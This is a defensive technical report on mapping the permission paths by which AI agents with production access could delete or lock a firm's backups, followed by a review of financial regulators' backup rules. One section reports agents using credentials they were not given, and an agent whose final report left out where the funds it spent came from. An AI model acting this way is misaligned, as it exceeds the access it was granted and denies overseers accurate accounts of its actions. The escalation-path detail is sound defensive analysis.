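| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 7 |
| Pipeline to management account | 3 | 7 |
| Identity provider to management account | 2 | 7 |
| Identity provider to root mailbox | 1 | 6 |
| Identity provider to Tom | 1 | 6 |
| Identity provider to Wei | 0 | 2 |

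After three changes, the agent has lost only the power to close the account. Separating Tom's sign-in from Entra doesn't help by itself, because Ines's and Wei's votes are still enough. After five changes, the agent can still stop new backups. It can also shut others out by disabling the Entra accounts of the staff who request access.

Of the 91 possible pairs of edges, three cut every route. Each consists of the edge from the production role to the identity provider and one of the three edges on the pipeline route.

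| Second edge to remove | What Tolland would have to do |
| --- | --- |
| Production role to pipeline | Stop production staff from maintaining the pipeline they use every day |
| Pipeline to management account | Apply organization policies from a separate pipeline that only the security team can change |
| Management account to backup account | Move the backup account to a second organization |

The separate pipeline is the easiest of these changes. Deleting the default administrator role wouldn't remove the edge, because the management account could then assign itself sign-in rights. To remove the edge to the identity provider, Tolland replaces the synchronized Global Administrator with an account that exists only in Entra. Everyone else signs in with a hardware key, so changing their password through the synchronization server wouldn't be enough to sign in as them.

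With those two edges gone, the agent can reach only the production role, the pipeline and Ines's session. It has one of the two votes it needs, and it can only stop or redirect new backups. Removing more edges can't prevent a production administrator from doing that, so Tolland needs an alarm that goes off when the newest copy is too old.

#### Cuts that a company can't make

*Limited Query Graph Connectivity Test* (2023) rules out a plain minimum cut for Active Directory because an algorithm can't identify which edges the business depends on. A permission may look redundant, yet removing it may still cause a major disruption, so someone has to check every removal by hand. In the doctoral thesis *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, Ngo (2026) therefore uses software that shows an administrator one attack path at a time and prompts for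 an edge that can be removed. For paths that nobody can cut, Ngo places decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them.

Tolland could also remove edges at the vault. A strict lock and a provider-managed key would protect the copies even from an administrator of the backup account. These protections would hold even if Tolland had missed an edge in the graph, which could undo the two-edge cut. Tolland would still need the cut because the management account could close the backup account.

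### What the tools find

BloodHound, a program from the security company SpecterOps, finds paths through graphs like this one. The free version takes data from collectors, including SharpHound for Active Directory and AzureHound for Entra ID and Azure. Ngo cites a 2025 report in which about 70% of users in the surveyed networks had at least one path to a critical system.

AWSHound, released in August 2026, adds AWS. It draws an edge only if service control policies and permissions boundaries leave the permission in place and, where AWS requires it, the resource's own policy allows the access. In a demonstration organization that SpecterOps built, the path runs from a user who can change the code of one function in a development account, through staging and production, to the management account. On a real organization with more than 500 accounts, AWSHound built about 160,000 nodes and 10.5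 million edges in around 15 minutes of processing.

Principal Mapper (PMapper) is an older free program that, according to NCC Group, models AWS users and roles as a directed graph. A company can query it to find which of them can carry out a given action, such as deleting recovery points, either directly or by taking on another role. *CloudLens* (2024) criticizes PMapper for missing ransomware and data theft, because it looks for routes to more privileges and has no view of data stores. That seems fair for PMapper's automatic checks, which wouldn't flag a role that can delete backups but isn't an administrator.

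AWS's own IAM Access Analyzer is easier to misread. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* explains that external-access findings treat everyone in the chosen organization as trusted. If Tolland chose its whole organization, a production role with rights over the backup account wouldn't appear in those findings. A newer kind of finding covers access from inside the organization. AWS's announcement says this feature checks selected storage buckets and databases daily but doesn't list backup vaults, so it mainly helps companies that keep backups as files in a bucket. It lists who has access, but the company still has to work out who can become those users and roles.

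Commercial products do more of this work. Risky Business' product listing *SpecterOps BloodHound Enterprise* describes continuous scans of Active Directory and Entra ID, a percentage score for exposure, and specific fixes.

#### How many paths they miss

Hu and Khurshid tested the accuracy of three free tools that look for ways to gain more privileges on AWS. They ran these tools and their own detector on configurations that each contained a known path. The table shows the share of paths that each tool missed.

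| Test | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 synthetic configurations | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| 31 public exercises | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| 2 real company configurations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

TAC missed none, but its developers used a language model to generate the synthetic configurations, partly from the same sources they used to build the detector. Two real configurations are also too few to give a reliable rate. Both contained paths of five or more steps, which suggests the tools do worst on long chains. Tolland's routes are shorter but cross more kinds of system.

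Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) reports 27 of 65 documented AWS escalation paths (42%) that no open-source tool it evaluated could detect. In haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths*, coverage ranges from 7% to 93%, but 44% of the paths came from the catalog of one of the five tools, so the top figure is weak evidence about the other tools. A company that gets a clean result from one scanner should assume that some paths remain.

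#### Edges to add by hand

These tests don't cover paths that leave the permission system, and backup paths often do.

- **Secrets in files.** AWSHound doesn't collect the values of stored secrets or the contents of functions' environment variables. It records who can read a stored secret, but its path search doesn't continue from there, because reading a secret doesn't always give the reader a new identity. For an agent that uses whatever it finds, the company should let the path continue.
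- **Mailboxes and phones.** Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security*, study Google and Apple accounts with graphs that include recovery methods as well as sign-in methods. A company can draw its root users and emergency accounts the same way.
- **Support desks.** A help desk that resets passwords needs an edge to everyone it can reset, and so does a vendor's support team that can let a locked-out customer back in.
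- **Links between providers.** AWSHound doesn't collect IAM Identity Center assignments, so the edge from an Entra group to an AWS role may be missing even if a company loads both clouds into BloodHound.
- **Backup services.** AWSHound has nine collectors, and none covers AWS Backup. The company has to add the vault, its lock and its approval team.

For Tolland, AWSHound would probably find the route through the pipeline and the management account. It would miss the other three, which depend on Identity Center, a mailbox and an approval service. If Tolland fixed only what AWSHound reported, it would be in the situation shown in the second row of the removal table, and all seven powers would still be reachable.

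### Agents that used access nobody assigned

The graph also depends on what counts as a source. Reports from 2026 show agents using credentials they didn't need for their tasks, so a graph that starts only from the needed ones could miss paths.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized actions in its tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). *AI Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions in UK Cyber Tests* (Jungco, 2026) reports that some of the 19 actions involved deception. Developers have disclosed similar behavior, including an experimental agent that used exposed credentials to get into additional online accounts (Lacsina, *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident*).

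In October, OpenAI described an agent that had spent test cryptocurrency, which had no real value, from a wallet it had no permission to use. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports OpenAI's conclusion that a model may act on its own estimate of the harm instead of getting the owner's permission. The agent's final report left out where the money came from, and OpenAI discovered the incident 91 days after it happened. A company therefore can't rely on an agent's own summary to learn which credentials it used.

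Agents also pick up credentials during ordinary office work. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant instructed to get one access token from a settings file. In ten sessions over three weeks, it read the whole file, which also held production passwords. The account comes from NordLayer, whose monitoring product found the incident, but the behavior is plausible because a program that opens a file usually reads all of it.

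These reports don't show how often agents exceed their assignments. Most of the incidents happened in tests or training, and a count of 19 means little without the number of runs. A reachability graph doesn't require that rate, though, because it shows only what an agent could do with a credential.

### Choosing the sources

It is safer to count everything the agent can technically use, whatever its instructions say, including files and environment variables on its machine, sessions in a browser it can control, and any approval it could give. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) adds that agents often choose a tool with more rights than the task requires, so a company shouldn't assume an agent will leave its strongest credential unused.

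The graph also needs to include other agents, with an edge in each direction between any two that exchange messages. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats any channel between two agents as two-way, because the agent that receives a task can influence the sender through its reply. This probably overstates the danger in many cases, but leaving the edges out would mean assuming that neither agent ever follows the other's suggestions.

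At Tolland, a small change in the sources defeats the two-edge cut. Suppose Ines's agent can send messages to an assistant that handles Tom's approvals. The agent then reaches Tom in two rounds, the approval service has both votes in the third, and the agent reaches the backup account in the fourth. If instead a settings file on Ines's laptop contains the password of the root mailbox, the agent reaches the backup account in one round.

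In both cases, the simplest fix is to keep the credentials out of the agent's reach. Tom and Ines can give their approvals from devices where no agent runs, and Ines can delete the file after someone changes the password. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes. This is true, but the graph still has to show whether the agent can obtain another copy of the credential.

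### A denied-deletion drill

A company can test the graph by sending deletion requests that should fail. Nobody seems to have published a standard drill for backups, but a safe one is easy to design if every request targets something disposable.

1. Back up an empty test disk into the real vault with the shortest retention the vault allows, and write down the identifier of the recovery point.
2. Pause the agent. A person then uses the agent's credentials on the agent's machine. An agent told to try deleting a backup might succeed in some other way.
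3. Send one request to delete that recovery point, with its identifier typed in. A script that lists the vault and works through the results could destroy real copies if a permission turns out to be wrong.
4. Send the same kind of request as an authorized backup administrator, against a test copy in an unlocked test vault. This one should succeed. If it fails too, the request may have been malformed, and the earlier refusal proves nothing.
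5. Record the reason for each refusal, and check that the attempt appeared in the logs and raised an alarm.

The other powers need their own harmless targets. The last column shows the results Tolland should expect for the production role and the pipeline after it cuts the two edges.

| Power | Harmless test | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete a recovery point | The test copy | Refused |
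| Shorten retention | The test copy | Refused |
| Stop or redirect new backups | The schedule of a test database | Succeeds, and the alarm goes off |
| Delete the vault | An empty vault in the backup account with the same access policy | Refused |
| Destroy the encryption key | An unused key with the same permissions, with deletion canceled if the request succeeds | Refused |
| Close the owning account | An empty member account with the same protections | Refused |
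| Shut others out | A test user in the backup account | Refused |

Across the two credentials, that makes 14 requests, two of which should succeed. Tolland should also request the backup role, approve it from Ines's session, and confirm that the approval service still requires a second vote.

Some companies won't want to send even a harmless request to close an account. AWS's policy simulator sends nothing to the real resource, but SpecterOps notes that it tests only one action, one identity and one account at a time. Neither the simulator nor a direct request in the drill can test a chain of steps. If all 12 requests are refused, Tolland knows only that those two credentials can't destroy the backups in one step.

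A company can test whether a scanner finds longer chains by planting one in a test account. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding Labs* describes ready-made insecure setups that a company installs in its own AWS account and removes afterward. If the scanner misses the planted path, it would probably miss the same path in production.

### Running the analysis again

The traced paths go out of date as staff grant permissions, install software and sign in to new machines. Ngo criticizes earlier research for calculating defenses from a single snapshot, because those defenses become less effective as the graph changes. Sign-ins change fastest. In Active Directory, an administrator who signs in to an ordinary server can leave credentials in its memory, creating an edge that may last one afternoon and be gone before the nightly scan. A company can allow for this by keeping in the graph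 every edge it has seen in the past 30 days.

Hu and Khurshid suggest scanning each change to the permission files before it takes effect. This misses changes made directly in a console, so a nightly scan is still worthwhile. The scan can compare the new reachable set with the previous one and notify the backup team only if it has grown. Edges that people added by hand need an owner and a review date, because no collector will detect that the root mailbox has moved or an approver has left. A new agent, or a new tool for an existing one, is a reason to run the analysis the same day.

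To map a whole organization, AWSHound starts in the management account and assumes a role in every member account. SpecterOps' example uses the default administrator role, which could delete resources the scanner only needs to read, so a company should create a read-only role for it. If that role is missing from an account, AWSHound logs the failure and skips the account. A well-isolated backup account may therefore be absent from the graph, in which case finding no paths to it would not show that none exist.

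The scan should run from the backup team's systems, and its results should stay there, because the graph lists the routes to the company's backups and a production agent that found the file could read it.

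## What financial regulators require

Tolland Print can decide for itself which paths to cut, but a bank or an insurer also has to satisfy its supervisors. The rules mostly don't go as far as requiring a particular vault, although vendors may say the law does. Few of the rules deal directly with who administers the backups.

Two designs from earlier sections serve as test cases. In the first, a firm has one AWS organization and keeps its copies in a separate backup account, in a vault with a compliance lock. In the second, the firm has one Entra tenant and an Azure vault with immutability turned on but not locked. A Resource Guard in another subscription requires a second person to approve turning immutability off. Both designs stop an agent that administers only production from deleting the copies. They don't fully stop an agent that controls the AWS management account in the first design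 or has Global Administrator rights in the second.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU regulation on technology risk in finance. It has applied since January 17, 2025, to more than 22,000 financial entities and their technology suppliers, according to Object First, a backup vendor.

Article 12 requires firms to document which data they back up, how often, and how they restore it, and to test both backup and restoration periodically. Under paragraph 3, a firm that restores data using its own systems must use systems that are "physically and logically segregated from the source ICT system" (quoted from Advisera's *Article 12*). The firm must also protect these systems from unauthorized access and corruption.

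The paragraph doesn't define the source system, which could be production or the place where the firm stores its backups. In February 2024, somebody asked the EU's supervisors which one it meant. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, didn't explicitly choose between the two in its reply, *DORA038*, but wrote that firms must restore onto systems "not directly connected with the main one", which suggests production. On this reading, the duty applies to the machines a firm restores onto, and the paragraph doesn't specify where the firm must keep its backups.

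Vendors read the article more broadly. Keepit, which sells backups, claims in *Cyber storage and DORA* that backup systems must be physically and logically separate from production systems. Object First stays closer to the text by describing segregated, tamper-protected "recovery systems", but a buyer could easily take that to mean the stored copies. Separate and immutable copies are a good idea, but paragraph 3 doesn't require either.

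The general rules on administration in DORA's technical standards, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774, require firms to separate duties, grant privileged access only as needed, and use dedicated accounts for administrative work where possible. Whoever approves a change to a system must be independent of those who request it and carry it out. This presumably applies to changing a backup retention setting, but it is less clear whether it applies to deleting a single recovery point. The standards don't require a separate identity provider for backups.

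Either test design could meet paragraph 3, but only if the firm adds an isolated place to restore to instead of restoring directly over its production systems. On AWS, this could be a recovery account with no link to production, preferably in another region, because a customer can't otherwise show that the hardware is separate. On Azure, it could be a separate subscription and network. The vault lock and the Resource Guard don't help meet this requirement, because they protect stored copies.

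### New York's cybersecurity regulation

New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) regulates banks, insurers and other firms that need a license under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. Its cybersecurity rules are Part 500 of Title 23 of the state's regulations. NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) added the main duties on backups, which firms have had to meet since November 1, 2024:

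- They must keep the backups they need to restore material operations, "adequately protected from unauthorized alterations or destruction".
- Their continuity plans must include procedures for copying essential information often enough and storing it offsite.
- They must test at least once a year whether they can restore critical data and systems from backups.

Small firms are exempt from all three. A firm qualifies if it has fewer than 20 employees and contractors, less than $7.5 million in annual revenue for three years, or less than $15 million in assets. Exempt firms must still follow the rules on privileged accounts, which took effect on May 1, 2025. Those rules require firms to limit how many of these accounts they have, what the accounts can do and when people use them, and to review all access every year. The largest firms must also monitor privileged activity and run a system for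 managing it.

*NY DFS 23 NYCRR 500 §500.16*, a compliance guide from The Art of Service, tells firms to keep backups "isolated from network connections". That phrase seems to come from an early draft of the regulation and isn't in the adopted version, which also doesn't mention immutability or a second approver.

The AWS design should provide adequate protection, but a separate account isn't necessarily offsite. Two accounts in the same region may use the same data centers, so the firm also needs a copy in another region. The Azure design is harder to justify, because a Global Administrator can get past a guard in the same tenant. Part 500 makes each firm's risk assessment the basis of its security program. If the assessment shows that an AI agent has the Global Administrator role, the firm would struggle to argue that the backups are adequately protected.

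### Guidance in the United States and Singapore

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of US banking regulators, publishes a handbook for the examiners who inspect banks' technology. The handbook's November 2019 business continuity booklet describes air-gapped backups as one way to keep a clean copy out of an attacker's reach, and examiners look at whether a bank tests its recovery. The booklet describes practices but, unlike Part 500, imposes no duties on banks. An examiner would probably accept the AWS design as a reasonable equivalent of an air gap. The Azure design has no equivalent, because the same tenant's administrators control both production and backups.

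Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, issued its current *Technology Risk Management Guidelines* in January 2021. They aren't legally binding, but the authority considers how well a firm follows them when assessing the firm's risk. The main passages on backups, as quoted in Unified Compliance's catalog of such rules, recommend that firms back up data regularly so they can recover it after corruption or deletion, and have a policy on backup frequency, retention, storage and secure destruction. The guidelines also recommend testing restores periodically and keeping backup media offline or offsite.

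Their section on access control includes a "never alone" principle, under which no single person should be able to perform sensitive system functions, which surely include deleting a bank's backups. The Azure design fits this principle well if the firm has switched on the step that requires a second person's approval. The AWS design serves the same purpose by preventing anyone from deleting the copies before they expire. However, a single administrator of the management account can still close the backup account, so the firm would need some other form of joint control over that action.

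### Hong Kong's tertiary backup

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, uses the term "secure tertiary data backup" for a third copy of data, kept in addition to production and the ordinary backups for use when an attack has destroyed both. The Hong Kong Association of Banks issued a guideline on these backups on April 30, 2021. In a circular the following month, *Secure Tertiary Data Backup* (2021), the HKMA said it expected every bank to assess critically whether it needed one. Retail banks and the larger foreign branches had to report their conclusions by November 30 of that year, and the boards of local banks had to endorse them.

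Banks therefore have to consider a tertiary backup but don't have to build one. HKMA's *TM-C-1 Supervisory Approach on Cyber Risk Management* (2024), a statutory guideline, only "promotes" its adoption. An AI-generated summary by a law firm, Timothy Loh LLP's *TM-C-1 Supervisory Approach on Cyber Risk Management* (2024), wrongly describes adoption as a requirement. HKMA has since become more insistent. In a circular of June 2, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026), it told banks that have a tertiary backup to review it, and banks that don't to revisit that decision.

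The association's guideline is stricter about the copy itself. According to a comparison by the backup vendor Veritas, the guideline's third principle is to have controls that keep critical data tamper-proof, accurate and complete. *Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA)*, a personal blog post (billyfung2010, 2024), lists an air gap and heterogeneity among the backup's characteristics. Heterogeneity presumably means that the backup uses different technology from the systems it protects.

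A vault lock on AWS keeps the data tamper-proof, but a bank that also runs production on AWS would struggle to show that the copy is heterogeneous. The Azure design is weaker because two people acting together could turn off immutability and then delete everything.

HKMA's advice for banks in the cloud bears on administrators more directly. HKMA's *Practice Guide on Cloud Adoption* (2026) lists good practices that banks may follow to meet its principles:

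- For backups, it suggests segregated or offline systems, for instance with another cloud provider or on the bank's own premises, and regular recovery tests.
- For risky privileged actions, it suggests maker-checker controls, in which one person prepares a change and another approves it.
- For sign-in, it suggests federation to unify identities across cloud and other environments.
- For encryption, it suggests that banks control their own keys where practicable.

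Applying the last two recommendations to a bank's backup account would weaken it. Federation would let in production's directory administrators, and an agent could delete the added key. The guide recommends federation only "where applicable", which leaves room for exceptions, and a backup account seems a good place to make one.

### Sheltered Harbor

Sheltered Harbor is a non-profit scheme that the US financial industry set up to protect customers' account data. Membership is voluntary and, according to the American Bankers Association, open to US banks, credit unions, broker-dealers, asset managers and their service providers. Members copy critical account data every night, in a standard format, into a vault that is encrypted, unchangeable and "completely separated from the institution's infrastructure, including all backups". They also prepare a plan for giving customers access to their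 data and money if everything else fails. An institution that does all this can apply for certification.

This is the strictest wording of the six, and the one-organization design probably doesn't meet it, because the management account has authority over both production and the vault. AWS's blueprint for the scheme, *Building a Sheltered Harbor compliant data vault on AWS*, avoids this problem by putting the vault outside the primary organization. It also pulls data in from production and opens the entry and exit zones only when needed. The Azure design fails more clearly, because Azure Backup generally keeps a virtual machine's vault in the production subscription. Neither the one-organization design nor the Azure design produces copies in the standard format by itself.

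### The duties side by side

| Text | Separation | Separate administrators | Immutable copy | Second approver | Restore tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DORA and its standards | Physical and logical, for the systems restored onto | Separate duties; dedicated accounts where possible | Not required | Independent approval of system changes | Periodic |
| New York, Part 500 | Offsite storage | Limits on privileged accounts | Not required | Not required | Every year |
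| FFIEC handbook | Air gap, as a practice | Separate duties, as a practice | Not prescribed | Not prescribed | Expected |
| Singapore's guidelines | Offline or offsite | Separate duties | Not prescribed | "Never alone" for sensitive functions | Periodic |
| Hong Kong's tertiary backup | Air gap | Left to the bank's governance | Yes, if the bank builds one | Good practice in the cloud | Good practice in the cloud |
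| Sheltered Harbor | Complete, including from other backups | Implied by the separation | Yes | Not named | Part of preparing for recovery |

None of the six explicitly requires backup administrators to sign in through a separate identity provider.

The next table gives a judgment of each design based on the wording. A supervisor who knows the firm could be stricter.

| Text | One AWS organization, locked vault | One Azure tenant, Resource Guard |
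| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA and its standards | Yes, with an isolated account for restores | Yes, with an isolated subscription for restores |
| New York, Part 500 | Probably, with a copy in another region | Doubtful if an agent could act as Global Administrator |
| FFIEC handbook | Probably | Weak, for lack of an air gap |
| Singapore's guidelines | Probably, with joint control of the management account | Probably, with a copy offline or offsite |
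| Hong Kong's tertiary backup | Doubtful if production is also on AWS | No, unless the bank locks immutability, and doubtful even then |
| Sheltered Harbor | No | No |

### AWS's accredited vault design

In *Resilience by design*, a post from September 2025, AWS claims that its work with financial customers, regulators, governing bodies and industry partners has produced "an accredited architecture for a Cloud Hosted Data Vault". The post doesn't name the accrediting body or the standard.

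AWS joined Sheltered Harbor's partner program in November 2024, and AWS (2024) announced that the two had defined an architecture together. But Sheltered Harbor certifies institutions, and AWS's blueprint describes the vault as "compliant and certifiable", not as certified. A machine-written summary on DEV Community of an AWS conference talk calls AWS the first cloud provider to achieve the standard, but AWS's own pages support only the claim that it was the first to join the partner program.

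In January 2025 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), an industry body for the UK financial sector, published *Cloud-Hosted Data Vaulting: Good Practice Guidance*. *CMORG*, a summary by the security vendor Elastio, doesn't mention any accreditation of AWS, and bodies don't usually accredit products against good practice guidance.

AWS also cites a review by the consultancy Cohasset Associates, which evaluated the lock on Amazon's file storage against US rules on keeping trading records. The review covers only that feature. Even if the lock satisfies those rules, production administrators may still be able to close the account that contains the storage.

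The accreditation claim is therefore unverified. A bank that wants to rely on it should ask AWS who issued the accreditation, against which document, and whether it covers the bank's own configuration. The same questions apply to product listings. For example, the AWS Marketplace listing *AWS-Hosted Data Vault* advertises an architecture that meets "the expectations of regulators" without naming a regulator.

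According to Elastio, CMORG's guidance requires firms to check data for corruption and anomalies before they secure it, without running any of it. Elastio sells such checks, but it is right that a locked vault isn't enough, because the lock preserves damaged data as well as good data. DORA instead requires integrity checks and reconciliation after a recovery, according to The Art of Service's *DORA-Art.12*. A firm that checks only after recovery may find out during an incident that none of its copies is usable.

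### AI agents and penalties

HKMA's June 2026 circular on AI warns that attackers can use the newest models to find and exploit unknown flaws with little human help, so banks should expect more breaches and prepare to recover from them. HKMA is also developing a framework for testing recovery from an actual breach and plans a first trial in late 2026. The circular doesn't discuss banks' own AI agents, and neither DORA's Article 12 nor Part 500 contains a rule written for agents with administrator rights.

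Part 500 covers agents indirectly. Its definition of a privileged account includes service accounts that can change other accounts or system settings, so its limits on privileged access apply to an agent running under such an account. An insurer that gives an agent standing administrator rights in production and backups, when the agent only installs updates, would be breaking those limits even if nothing goes wrong. The multi-factor authentication rule less clearly covers agents, because it applies to any "individual" who uses a system.

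If the same agent deletes the insurer's backups by mistake, the insurer's duty to report is less clear. Firms must notify NYDFS within 72 hours of determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred. The definition covers acts or attempts "to gain unauthorized access to, disrupt or misuse" a system, and a lawyer could argue that an agent cleaning up storage was attempting none of these. An insurer that can no longer restore its operations would be unwise to rely on that argument. If it pays a ransom because its backups are gone, it must report the payment within 24 hours and explain within 30 days which alternatives it considered.

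The insurer's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must also sign a yearly statement, due by April 15, on whether the firm materially complied with Part 500. A single failure to meet an obligation counts as a violation. In setting a penalty, NYDFS weighs factors such as the harm to consumers, the firm's good faith and whether it had ignored earlier findings by examiners. DORA leaves penalties to the EU's member states, so a bank's penalty for the same missing restore test could differ between France and Ireland.
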